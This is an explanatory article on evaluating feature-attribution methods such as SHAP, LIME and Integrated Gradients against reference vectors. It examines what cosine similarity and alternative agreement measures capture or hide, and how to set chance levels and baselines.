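# Scoring feature-importance explanations against a reference: cosine similarity and what agreement shows

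## What is a feature-importance explanation, and how is one scored against a reference?

A feature-importance explanation, or attribution, is a vector of scores, one for each input of a predictive model, that measure how much that input mattered. If the model estimates the risk of diabetes, the inputs (or features) might be a patient's glucose level, body mass index and blood pressure. If it sorts film reviews into good and bad, they are the words of the review. People want attributions mainly for large models, such as neural networks, because they can't easily tell from the parameters why one patient got a high risk and another a low one.

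Dozens of methods produce attributions, and they often disagree. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) applied four methods to one positive prediction of a neural network for diabetes. One method counted body mass index as evidence for diabetes, and another counted it as evidence against. A common way to decide which attribution to believe is to compare each one with a reference, a vector of scores that one already has some reason to trust. The agreement score is often the cosine similarity, which is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths and runs from -1 to 1.

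### One small model, two correct attributions

The model f(x) = 2·x1 + x2 outputs 1 for the input (-1, 3). Even though the model is fully known, the question "how much did each feature matter?" has two reasonable answers.

One answer is each feature's sensitivity, which is how much the output changes per unit change in that feature. In a linear model, a feature's sensitivity is its weight, so the sensitivities here are (2, 1). Together they form a vector called the gradient.

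The other answer is each feature's contribution, which is how much its value adds to the output relative to a baseline input that stands for "feature absent". With the baseline input (0, 0), the first feature contributes 2·(-1) = -2 and the second contributes 1·3 = 3. The contributions (-2, 3) sum to 1, which is the output for the actual input minus the output for the baseline. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) calls this property completeness.

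The first feature matters more by sensitivity, but the second matters more by contribution, and the first pulls the output down. Both answers are valid. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with an example about money. A model predicts capital in ten years as 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. Sensitivity is the right measure for deciding where to put the next dollar, and it favours the second investment by nearly ten to one. But if the investor has put $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the first contributes $105,000 of the final capital and the second only $10,000.

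Contributions depend on the baseline, which someone has to choose. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that a baseline is needed because when people blame a cause for an outcome, they compare the outcome with what happens when the cause is absent. For images, they suggest a black image as the baseline. The mean of the data is another common choice. In the small model, moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (-1, 0) changes the contributions from (-2, 3) to (0, 3), even though the model and the input stay the same. The first feature's contribution becomes zero because its value in the input equals its value in the new baseline.

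### What the common methods return

Gradient saliency, the simplest method, takes the derivative of the output with respect to each feature at the given input. Here it returns the sensitivities, (2, 1). Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the feature's value, which gives the contributions, (-2, 3).

Both methods use the model's gradient at a single point, which can be uninformative. Sundararajan and colleagues give a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so both methods give the feature a score of zero, although it is responsible for the whole rise. Their own method, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies each feature's average by the change in that feature. In the small model the gradient is (2, 1) everywhere on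 the line and the features change by -1 and 3, so the result is again (-2, 3).

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. It starts from the model's average prediction, reveals the features one at a time, records how much each shifts the expected prediction, and averages these shifts over all orders. Suppose the two features are independent and each has mean zero. Revealing x1 first takes the prediction from 0 to -2, and x2 then takes it to 1. In the opposite order, the prediction goes from 0 to 3 and back to 1. The shifts are -2 and 3 in both orders, so SHAP also returns the contributions. For any linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP score is its weight times its distance from its mean. If both means were 1 instead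 of zero, the scores for the same prediction would be (-4, 2).

LIME fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the behaviour of the complicated model near one input. For a text, it makes copies with words deleted at random (5,000 by default) and gets the complicated model's prediction for each. It then runs a regression of the predictions on the presence or absence of each word, giving more weight to copies with fewer deletions. The regression coefficients are the attribution.

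Whether LIME returns sensitivities or contributions depends on the inputs to that regression. If the inputs are the continuous features themselves, LIME's output on a linear model is proportional to the weights, as *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves, so here it would be some multiple of (2, 1). If the inputs are on/off switches, as with words, LIME returns something close to contributions. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) shows that, for a linear model, a word's coefficient is approximately the word's weight times its value in the document. The same is true of images. In an experiment in *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021), a patch of zero-valued pixels got a coefficient of zero even though the linear model gave it high weights, because LIME switched patches off by setting them to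 zero, which left this patch unchanged.

A LIME explanation also depends on LIME's settings. One of these is the bandwidth, which controls how quickly a copy's weight falls as the copy becomes less like the original. When Mardaoui and Garreau varied the bandwidth, the coefficient of the word "came" in one document changed from negative to positive. They know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth.

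Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SHAP agree on the small model because it is linear and the three share a baseline. Ancona and colleagues proved the same for a wider group of contribution methods. On nonlinear models, these methods sometimes give different results.

Attributions also differ in whether they keep their signs. A signed score shows whether a feature raised or lowered the output, so the -2 above means that the first feature lowered it. Many saliency maps report absolute values, which would turn the contributions into (2, 3). This hides the opposing effect, and the scores no longer sum to the output. Ancona and colleagues left absolute saliency maps out of their comparison for this reason.

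Attributions also differ in scope. A local attribution concerns one prediction, and a global attribution gives one vector for the whole model. The weights (2, 1) can serve as a global attribution because they hold at every input. The contributions are local because they depend on the input. At (1, 0), for example, they are (2, 0). Ancona and colleagues use the terms differently. They call what is here a sensitivity "local" and a contribution "global", even when both concern a single prediction. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) do the same in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations*, and add that the two kinds capture different things and that evaluators should compare them separately.

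### The scoring procedure

Studies differ in detail, but a comparison with a reference usually runs as follows.

1. Choose the reference. It may be a separate vector for each input or a single vector for the whole model. For linear models, as Rawal and colleagues note, a common choice is to use the model's coefficients as the reference for every input.
2. Align the features. Position five in the attribution and position five in the reference must stand for the same thing. This takes some work when a method scores image patches and the reference marks pixels, or when a model splits words into fragments and human annotators marked whole words.
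3. Decide on signs and normalisation. One can keep signs or take absolute values, keep all features or only the top few, rescale the vectors or leave them alone. LIME on a linear model may return a multiple of the weights, for instance, so a measure that is sensitive to overall size would penalise it for its units. Cosine similarity would not.
4. Compute the similarity for each input. Besides cosine similarity, Akhavan Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, lists Euclidean distance, Spearman's rank correlation and the F1 score among the usual measures.
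5. Average over the inputs in the dataset, and report the mean as the method's score.

The third step can change the score a lot. Suppose the attribution is the gradient, (2, 1), and the reference is the vector of contributions, (-2, 3). The dot product is -4 + 3 = -1, the lengths are √5 and √13, and the cosine similarity is about -0.12. With absolute values, the reference becomes (2, 3), the dot product is 7, and the similarity rises to about 0.87, even though the model, input and method are the same. A reader who sees only the final average cannot tell whether it was computed with absolute values, or whether the method did moderately well on all inputs or very well on some and badly on the rest.

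### Faithfulness and plausibility

An agreement score measures how similar an attribution is to a reference, but people usually want to know whether the attribution is right about the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two qualities that evaluations often confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people.

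An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and vice versa. Suppose everyone who uses the small model believes that only x1 matters. They would find the attribution (1, 0) plausible, but it would be unfaithful because the model also uses x2. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind in this situation, because the judge would have no reason to doubt it.

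They also describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who use this system make better decisions because they can tell from the highlighted punctuation that the answer is wrong. The explanation is useful, and it looks plausible when it highlights content words, but it has no connection with how the model reached its answer. So evidence that an explanation helps its users doesn't show that it is faithful.

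Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any method to be perfectly faithful. An explanation simplifies the model, so it loses information and will be inaccurate on some inputs. They want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. An agreement score can show degrees of agreement, but it measures faithfulness only if the reference correctly describes the model.

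### Where the reference comes from

Four kinds of reference are in common use, and they answer different questions.

| Reference | Source of its scores | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| A known model's weights | A model simple enough to read, such as a linear regression | Does the method recover what this model computes? |
| The data's generating features | The rule that someone wrote to produce artificial data | Does the attribution pick out the features that determine the correct answer? |
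| Human annotation | Words or image regions that people marked as evidence | Does the attribution match what people consider relevant? |
| Another method's output | A second attribution for the same prediction | Do the two methods give the same account? |

Only the first of these comes from the model being explained, and it is available only when that model is simple enough to read. The last is a proxy reference, which is itself an estimate and can be wrong in the same way as the attribution it is supposed to check.

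For most models of interest, no true attribution exists to serve as the reference. Akhavan Rahnama describes a contradiction in wanting true importance scores for every input. If anyone could extract them from a black-box model, it would not be a black box, and nobody would need the explanation method. Evaluators therefore use substitutes, and with most substitutes a low score is ambiguous. The method may have misdescribed the model, or it may have correctly described a model that does not work the way the reference assumes. Akhavan Rahnama calls this ambiguity the blame problem.

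Knowing exactly what a model computes does not always determine the correct explanation either. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of its two inputs, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). The output is 1. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first feature, because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value gives each feature half the credit, because neither can raise the output until the other is present. Sundararajan and colleagues generally favour their own method, but they concede that preferring one of these two answers is "somewhat subjective". A survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* by Sarpong and Commey (2026), goes further and holds that an attribution has meaning only relative to the assumptions that define it, including the baseline. Choosing a reference also means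 choosing a definition of importance, so a method based on a different definition can score badly without having made any error.

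## What does cosine similarity measure, and what does it ignore?

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. For an attribution a and a reference b with n features each, the formula is

cos(a, b) = (a1·b1 + a2·b2 + … + an·bn) / (|a|·|b|)

Here |a| is the length of a, the square root of a1² + a2² + … + an². Cosine similarity is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles, and -1 if they point in opposite directions.

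### What follows from the formula

Cosine similarity ignores the overall size of the scores. Multiplying every score in a by 100 multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by 100, so the result stays the same. This is convenient for methods whose units are arbitrary, such as LIME, but it also means that an attribution that overstates every contribution a hundredfold still has a cosine similarity of 1 with the correct one.

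Adding a constant to every score can change the cosine similarity. The vectors (1, -1) and (-1, 1) have a similarity of -1. Adding 2 to every score gives (3, 1) and (1, 3), whose similarity is 6/10 = 0.6. Rescaling signed attributions to run from 0 to 1 can therefore change the similarity, because it shifts the scores as well as stretching them.

Large scores dominate cosine similarity because the formula multiplies and squares the scores. Suppose the reference is (10, 1, 1, 1) and the attribution is (10, -1, -1, -1). The dot product is 100 - 3 = 97 and both lengths are √103, so the similarity is 0.94, although three of the four signs are wrong. If one of the small scores were for the applicant's sex in a lending model, an auditor would want to know about that error but could not detect it from the similarity alone.

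Cosine similarity is undefined for a vector of zeros because the formula would divide by zero. Gradient saliency returns such a vector wherever the model's output is locally flat.

### A reversed ranking that scores 0.82

*Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three features. The reference is (0.32, 0.20, 0.42), explanation A is (0.21, 0.10, 0.32), and explanation B is (0.21, 0.30, 0.12). A ranks the features in the same order as the reference (third, first, second), while B ranks them in the reverse order.

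For B, the dot product with the reference is 0.0672 + 0.0600 + 0.0504 = 0.1776. The two vectors have lengths of about 0.565 and 0.385, so their cosine similarity is 0.82, compared with 0.99 for A. A reader who saw only B's score would probably not guess that B ranks the features backwards.

The score is high because all the numbers are positive. No product in the sum can be negative, so the similarity can't fall below zero however badly the explanation orders the features. The dot product is the sum of two parts. The first is the number of features times the two averages, 3 · 0.313 · 0.21 = 0.197. The second comes from how the scores vary around their averages, and for B it is -0.020. B's similarity is therefore positive only because both vectors have positive averages. The vector (1, 1, 1), which treats all features alike, would get 0.96 against this reference, so a score of 0.82 is hard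 to interpret without knowing what an uninformative explanation would get.

Subtracting each vector's average removes that part. The reference becomes about (0.007, -0.113, 0.107), B becomes (0, 0.09, -0.09), and their cosine similarity is -0.999. Cosine similarity after this centring is the Pearson correlation of the original vectors, so adding a constant to every score in a vector leaves it unchanged. A's correlation with the reference is 0.999.

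However, centring discards the zero point. The vectors (3, 2, 1) and (1, 0, -1) have a Pearson correlation of 1, even though the third feature raises the output in one and lowers it in the other. Their cosine similarity is only 0.38. When scores are signed contributions, zero separates the features that raised the output from those that lowered it, so cosine similarity is usually the better choice. When all scores are positive, as in many saliency maps, Pearson correlation is much better at exposing an explanation like B.

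### Angles and distances

Some evaluators report Euclidean distance, the length of the difference between two vectors. If u and v both have length 1, the squared distance is |u|² + |v|² - 2·u·v, which equals 2(1 - cos(u, v)). So once all vectors are scaled to length 1, distance and cosine similarity rank competing explanations of the same prediction in the same order.

Without that scaling the two can disagree. Take the reference (2, 1). The attribution (4, 2) has a cosine similarity of 1 and a distance of 2.24, while (1, 2) has a similarity of 0.8 and a distance of 1.41. Euclidean distance favours the attribution that gets the proportions wrong. In the three-feature example both measures favour A, which is 0.18 from the reference, while B is 0.33 away. (Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues print 0.28 for B, but their vectors give 0.33.)

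Many software packages also offer "cosine distance", defined as 1 minus the cosine similarity. It is not strictly a distance, because it breaks the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. For example, the cosine distance is 0.29 from (1, 0) to (1, 1) and 0.29 from (1, 1) to (0, 1), but 1 from (1, 0) directly to (0, 1). Angles do obey the rule, and here they are 45°, 45° and 90°.

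Converting cosine similarity to an angle is useful when the reference is a proxy. Suppose an attribution has a similarity of 0.9 with the proxy, and the proxy has a similarity of 0.9 with the unknown truth. Each angle is about 26°, so the angle between the attribution and the truth is at most about 52°, and their similarity could be as low as about 0.62. If both similarities were 0.7, the attribution could be at right angles to the truth.

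### Other measures

Spearman's rank correlation replaces each score with its rank and takes the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Kendall's τ is the share of feature pairs that the two vectors put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Both use the order of the features and ignore the size of the gaps between their scores. Both give 1 for A and -1 for B.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, started from what users look at. They interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly use explanation methods and asked when two explanations disagree. Twenty-one named different sets of top features, 19 named different signs, 18 named a different order among the top features, and 16 named a different order between particular features of interest, such as salary and credit score. From these answers the researchers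 built six measures. Four of them look only at the k features with the largest absolute scores in each explanation:

- Feature agreement is the fraction of the top k that the two explanations share.
- Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists.
- Sign agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same sign in both.
- Signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same sign.

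Rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement apply to any set of features the user selects. Rank correlation is Spearman's correlation over that set, and pairwise rank agreement is the fraction of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

With k = 2, the reference's top features are features 3 and 1, in that order, and B's are features 2 and 1. They share one of two, so feature agreement is 0.5. Rank agreement is also 0.5, because B completely reverses the reference's ranking of the three features, which leaves feature 1 in second place. With k = 3, feature agreement is 1 for any explanation, since the top three include every feature.

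Several studies use variants of top-k overlap. The Jaccard index divides the number of shared features by the number that appear in either list, which gives 1/3 for B. Rank-biased overlap also accounts for order. It averages the overlap at every depth of the list (for B, 0 at depth one, 1/2 at depth two and 1 at depth three), with weights that shrink further down. *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (2025) describes the parameter that sets how fast the weights shrink, which lets the evaluator decide how much the top of the list should count.

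For users who need the actual scores, *Interpretability in Symbolic Regression* (Aldeia and de França, 2024) pairs cosine similarity with the normalised mean squared error, which is the sum of squared differences between attribution and reference, divided by the sum of squared differences between the reference's scores and their average. Perfect agreement gives 0, and assigning the reference's average to every feature gives 1. B gets 4.62, and even A gets 1.32, because its scores are all about 0.1 too low. A has the right order and almost the right direction, but its scores are less accurate as amounts than three equal scores of 0.31 would be.

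Human annotators usually supply a binary mask, which marks each feature as relevant or not. Suppose they marked the first and third features. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen marked feature has a higher score than a randomly chosen unmarked one. It is 1 for A and 0 for B. The F1 score also requires a cut-off to turn the attribution into a mask. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of selected features that the annotators marked) and recall (the share of marked features that the attribution selected). If the top two features are selected, A gets 1 and B gets 0.5.

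| Measure | A | B | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.99 | 0.82 | Overall scale |
| Pearson correlation | 0.999 | -0.999 | Overall scale and average level |
| Spearman, Kendall | 1 | -1 | Everything but the order |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 1 | 0 | Everything but the order |
| Feature agreement, top 2 | 1 | 0.5 | Sizes, signs, order, and features below the top 2 |
| Rank agreement, top 2 | 1 | 0.5 | Sizes, signs, and features below the top 2 |
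| Sign agreement, top 2 | 1 | 0.5 | Sizes, order, and features below the top 2 |
| Signed rank agreement, top 2 | 1 | 0.5 | Sizes, and features below the top 2 |
| Normalised squared error (0 is best) | 1.32 | 4.62 | Nothing, since only identical vectors get 0 |
| AUC against the mask | 1 | 0 | Sizes, and order among the marked features |
| F1 against the mask, top 2 | 1 | 0.5 | Sizes, and order within the top 2 |

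Neighbouring pixels in an image are related, but cosine similarity also ignores position. If an attribution puts all its weight on one pixel and the reference puts all its weight on the next, the similarity is 0, just as it would be if the two pixels were in opposite corners. Structural similarity, a measure from image processing, compares the brightness, contrast and local pattern of two maps window by window and averages the results. It depends on which pixels are neighbours, so it suits maps that people will judge by eye, though a small shift can still lower it considerably.

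Measures for images also differ in which mistakes they penalise. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, a 2016 paper on predicting where people look in a picture, compares Pearson correlation with a score called SIM. SIM scales both maps to sum to 1, then adds up the smaller value at each pixel. Pearson correlation penalises extra and missed regions equally, while SIM penalises missed regions much more than extra ones. SIM therefore suits users who would rather have extra regions in a map than missed ones.

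### Signs and zeros

Taking absolute values before the comparison can turn total disagreement into perfect agreement. The vectors (2, -1) and (-2, 1) have a cosine similarity of -1, but taking absolute values turns both into (2, 1), which gives a similarity of 1. A study that uses absolute values will report scores at least as high as if it had kept the signs, because this step leaves the vectors' lengths unchanged and makes every term in the dot product positive or zero.

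Whether losing the signs matters depends on the use. One of the data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another, and considered this a clear disagreement. Absolute values would be a mistake for that user. But if annotators marked words as relevant without noting whether they count for or against the prediction, the reference has no signs to compare, and absolute values are reasonable. One can also check signs separately. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) first measures the percentage of positions where two explanations have different signs, drops the explanation methods that exceed 15%, and then computes Kendall's τ on the positive pixels.

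How negative similarities are treated can depend on a software default. teex, an open-source Python toolbox for scoring explanations, computes cosine similarity with signs but by default returns the absolute value, so an attribution exactly opposite to the reference gets 1. According to the function's description, negative similarities become 0, but that happens only under a non-default setting.

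teex also has to deal with vectors of zeros, and it does so by adding 0.0001 to one randomly chosen entry. In the three-feature example, an explanation consisting of zeros would get 0.57, 0.35 or 0.74, depending on which entry the program happened to pick. The F1 score has a similar problem. By default teex counts a feature as selected if its absolute score is above 0.5, and no score in the example is that high. The reference and explanation B both become all zeros, the program flips the same random entry in each, and B gets a perfect 1. Anyone who uses such a toolbox should look at how many inputs trigger these rules before trusting the average.

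### Averaging over many inputs

An evaluator can compute the cosine similarity for each prediction and average the results, or average the references and attributions first and compute one similarity. These two methods can give very different results. Suppose that for one input the reference is (1, 0) and the attribution is (0, 1), and that for another input they are swapped. Both similarities are 0, so their mean is 0. But the average reference and the average attribution are both (0.5, 0.5), so their similarity is 1, because the attribution errors on the two inputs cancel out.

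The average attribution can also match the average reference less closely than the individual attributions match theirs. Suppose two inputs have references (1, 0) and (0, 1), and attributions (10, 0) and (0, 1). Each similarity is 1, but the average attribution, (5, 0.5), has a similarity of only 0.77 to the average reference, (0.5, 0.5), because the input with large scores dominates the average. Averaging the per-input similarities gives every input equal weight, whatever the size of its scores.

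For local explanations, then, the comparison should come before the averaging. Aldeia and de França follow this order, and compare a single pair of vectors only when the explanation is global. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026), which studies scores for training documents instead of input features, also computes rank correlations for each test case before averaging them.

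To describe a whole model, researchers have to combine explanations across inputs, and they can limit the influence of inputs with large scores by ranking first. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) rank the regions within each medical image or photograph, take each region's median rank over all images, and correlate these profiles between models. An image with very large attribution values therefore counts no more than any other. The correlation compares which regions the models generally rely on, and it can be high even if their explanations of individual images differ.

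### Ranks or the whole vector?

Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues recommend Spearman's rank correlation as the main measure. Applications often show users a short list of features in order of absolute score, so small score changes that leave the order intact don't matter to those users. Ranks also allow comparisons between methods whose scores mean different things. The practitioners in the study by Krishna and colleagues would mostly agree, since they typically look at the top five to ten features, and 24 of the 25 said that different methods' scores are not directly comparable.

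A sparse explanation can have a low cosine similarity to the reference even when every feature it lists is correct. LIME by default reports only ten features, and a missing feature counts as a zero in the cosine formula. If a hundred features mattered equally and an explanation correctly listed ten of them, its cosine similarity to the reference would be √(10/100), or 0.32. Because of LIME's sparsity, *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) uses Spearman's correlation and the Jaccard index of the top ten features instead of comparing exact scores.

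These are good arguments for measures that focus on the top of the list, but Spearman's correlation doesn't do that. Swapping the features in first and second place lowers it exactly as much as swapping those in ninth and tenth. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, which is that if a dataset has many unimportant features, their order varies at random and lowers every method's score.

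Cosine similarity depends mostly on the largest scores, which can be an advantage. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder, 2022) gives an example with the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great". Two explanations give "great" scores of 1.00 and 0.80. They score the other six words between 0.01 and 0.06 but rank them in opposite orders. Kendall's τ is -0.43 because the explanations order 15 of the 21 pairs of words differently, and all 15 contain only words that hardly matter. The Pearson correlation and the cosine similarity are both 0.99.

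Jukić and colleagues conclude that Pearson correlation is the better measure of agreement, and they also point out that it was consistently higher than Kendall's τ in their experiments on four text datasets. The higher values are weaker evidence than they seem, because the two measures are on different scales. For normally distributed scores, τ equals (2/π)·arcsin(r), where r is the Pearson correlation, so an r of 0.45 corresponds to a τ of about 0.30. For one pair of methods they report 0.45 and 0.31, close to the formula's prediction. For another pair, on film reviews, they report 0.94 and 0.68, where the formula would give 0.78. Noise among unimportant words may explain some of the gap between the two measures, but probably not most of it.

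*Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* raises another objection to cosine similarity, rejecting it for images because random vectors with many entries are nearly at right angles to each other. This seems a poor reason, since it means only that unrelated signed vectors score near zero, as they also do with the correlation that the paper uses instead.

For a list that people read from the top, top-k agreement or rank-biased overlap is a better measure than Spearman's correlation or cosine similarity. Cosine similarity can miss a change at the very top. The vectors (0.30, 0.29, 0) and (0.29, 0.30, 0) have a similarity above 0.999, but a bank that must tell an applicant the main reason for a refusal would give a different reason in each case. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) makes the same point about Euclidean distance. Top-k measures, though, can change abruptly when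 two scores are almost tied. *MCIR* (2026) reports Kendall's τ for the full ranking and the Jaccard index for the top features separately, which at least lets readers see where a disagreement lies.

Cosine similarity is most useful when someone will use the whole vector, and it has an exact meaning for sensitivities. When the reference is the model's true gradient and a user changes all the features by a small step in the direction of the attribution, the output rises by the cosine similarity times the largest rise that any step of the same length could produce. If the three-feature reference were a gradient, a step along explanation B would achieve 82% of the greatest possible rise, despite the reversed ranking. B is therefore a fairly good guide for moving the output, but a bad one for choosing which feature to change first.

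## How high must a score be to mean anything?

A cosine similarity of 0.6 can be strong evidence of agreement in one comparison and worse than chance in another. To interpret a score, we need to know the chance level and the noise ceiling. The chance level is the score an uninformative explanation would get. The noise ceiling is the score a correct explanation would get when random errors affect the attribution, the reference or both.

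### Chance levels for signed scores

If an attribution is a random vector, equally likely to point in any direction, its average cosine similarity with a fixed reference is 0, because each direction is as likely as its opposite. Rotating both vectors so that the reference lies along the first axis doesn't change the angle between them, so the similarity equals the first coordinate of the rotated attribution, scaled to length 1. With d features, the squares of the scaled attribution's coordinates sum to 1, so each averages 1/d. The similarity therefore has a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 0.1 for 100 features and 0.01 for 10,000. *Axis Tour* (2024) shows that, for large d, this standard deviation also holds for many kinds of independent scores with mean zero.

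With few features, high scores often arise by chance. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives the exact density of the similarity z for random attributions in an appendix. It is proportional to (1 - z²)^((d-3)/2), where d is the number of features. For three features the exponent is zero, so all values from -1 to 1 are equally likely and 10% of random attributions score above 0.8. The share falls to 2.8% for five features and about 0.2% for ten. These shares double if the software returns the absolute value of the similarity, as teex does by default.

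A single score of 0.8 on a three-feature model is therefore weak evidence, especially if the evaluator tried several settings and reported the best. Among ten independent random attributions, the probability that at least one exceeds 0.8 is 1 - 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Averaging over inputs helps if the scores are independent, since the mean of 100 independent random scores has a standard deviation of 0.06. If the reference is a linear model's weights and the method returns the same vector for every input, 100 inputs provide no more evidence than one.

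With many features, a score can be far above chance and still show very little agreement. For 10,000 features, a similarity of 0.05 is five standard deviations above zero, although the vectors are 87° apart.

### Chance levels for non-negative scores

Chance levels are much higher when no score is negative, as in many saliency maps. For long vectors with independent entries, the similarity approaches

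E[a]·E[b] / √(E[a²]·E[b²])

Here E[a] is the average score in the attribution and E[a²] is the average squared score. If the scores in both vectors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the averages are 1/2 and the average squares are 1/3, so the limit is (1/4)/(1/3) = 0.75. *Interpreting the Curse of Dimensionality from Distance Concentration and Manifold Effect* (2024) also finds this value. For the absolute values of normally distributed scores, the limit is 2/π, or about 0.64. Taking absolute values can thus raise the similarity of two unrelated maps from about 0 to 0.64.

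The formula also gives higher scores to flat attributions. The ratio E[a]/√E[a²] is 1 for a constant vector and falls as the scores become more uneven. Against a reference with evenly spread values, a constant attribution scores 0.87 and one with exponentially distributed scores (many small, a few large) scores 0.61, though neither contains any information. If the reference is a mask that covers a quarter of the pixels, a constant map scores √(1/4) = 0.50, so a method that scores 0.45 against that mask does worse than treating all pixels alike.

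| Comparison | Chance level |
|---|---|
| Cosine, random signed scores | 0, with standard deviation 1/√d |
| Cosine, absolute values of normal scores | 0.64 |
| Cosine, scores spread evenly from 0 upward | 0.75 |
| Cosine, exponential scores | 0.50 |
| Cosine, constant map against a mask covering a quarter of the pixels | 0.50 |
| Pearson, Spearman, Kendall | 0 |
| AUC | 0.5 |
| Feature agreement, top k of d features | k/d |

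Raw scores from different datasets may not be comparable, because their chance levels differ. Han and Kim (2026), in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, studied models that predict where certain proteins bind to DNA. Each protein prefers a short pattern of DNA letters, called a motif. The score is the share of the motif that falls within the highest-scoring stretch of the attribution. For a motif of length L in a window of N letters, the chance level is L/(N - L + 1). Across 268 proteins, the chance level ranges from 0.012 to 0.043 solely because the motifs differ in length.

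Han and Kim correct a score s for a chance level π with (s - π)/(1 - π), which is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement. For two proteins, this changes raw overlaps of 0.009 and 0.013 to about -0.04, so these attributions located the motif no better than chance. Han and Kim also rejected a published ranking of five proteins that placed GATA1 below MAX, based on the corrected scores. This is less convincing because, in their own models, GATA1 already scored higher than MAX before the correction (0.50 to 0.34).

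### Structure that comes from the input

The formulas assume independent entries, but real attributions and references share structure that comes from the input. An explanation can therefore score above the chance level given by the formulas without containing any information about the model.

Smoothness is one such structure. Grad-CAM, a popular method for image models, computes its scores on a coarse grid, often 7 by 7, and then enlarges the result. If two unrelated maps of signed scores each contain only 49 independent values, the standard deviation of their cosine similarity is about 0.14, compared with 0.004 if all 50,176 pixels of a 224 by 224 image had independent scores.

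Position matters too, because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle. *Top-down Visual Saliency Guided by Captions* (2016) found that, on average, saliency maps pointed at the right object only slightly more often than a baseline that always pointed at the centre of the picture. Texts have similar regularities, and *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) measures how strongly attribution methods favour particular words and positions. If a method and the human annotators both favour, say, the start of a text, they will agree more often whatever the model does.

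A further problem with gradient times input is that every attribution contains the input as a factor. For example, an image of a digit might have a fifth of its pixels at 1 and the rest at 0. Multiplying it by two unrelated random vectors in place of gradients, then taking absolute values, gives two maps with a cosine similarity of about 0.64, because both are zero on the background. Shuffling the pixels of one map lowers the similarity to about 0.13. Centring doesn't solve the problem, since the Pearson correlation of the unshuffled maps is still about 0.58. The same happens with any data in which most features are zero, such as word counts.

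Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) observed this in real networks in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. When they replaced the trained weights with random ones, the maps from gradient times input still resembled the originals, and rank correlations of the absolute scores stayed high. When the scores kept their signs, the correlations fell to about zero.

### Choosing a baseline

Formulas can't account for all this structure, so evaluators should measure the chance level by scoring uninformative explanations the same way as real ones. The result depends on which kind of uninformative explanation they use.

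Random noise is the easiest baseline to beat. Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient maps with random masks and found correlations within 0.002 of zero, so almost any smooth or centred map would look good by comparison.

A permuted baseline keeps the attribution's scores but assigns them to features in random order. In the earlier three-feature example, explanation B had a cosine similarity of 0.82 with the reference. Its three scores can be arranged in six orders. The average similarity across these orders is 0.91, and B's order has the lowest. With the correction above, B gets -0.98. Explanation A, which ranked the features correctly, gets 0.93.

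The same shuffling gives a p-value, which is the share of orders that score at least as high as the actual one. For A it is 1/6, the smallest value possible with three features, so a single input with three features can never give a significant result. When many features are zero in both vectors, as in the digit image, the shuffling should include only the other features. Otherwise an explanation gets a lower p-value just for leaving the background blank.

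Model-free baselines are stricter because they use the input but not the model. For images, a good choice is an edge detector, which highlights sharp changes in brightness and needs no training. Adebayo and colleagues found its output strikingly similar to some saliency maps. If an edge map matches the human annotation as well as the attribution does, the attribution's score is no evidence that the attribution describes the model.

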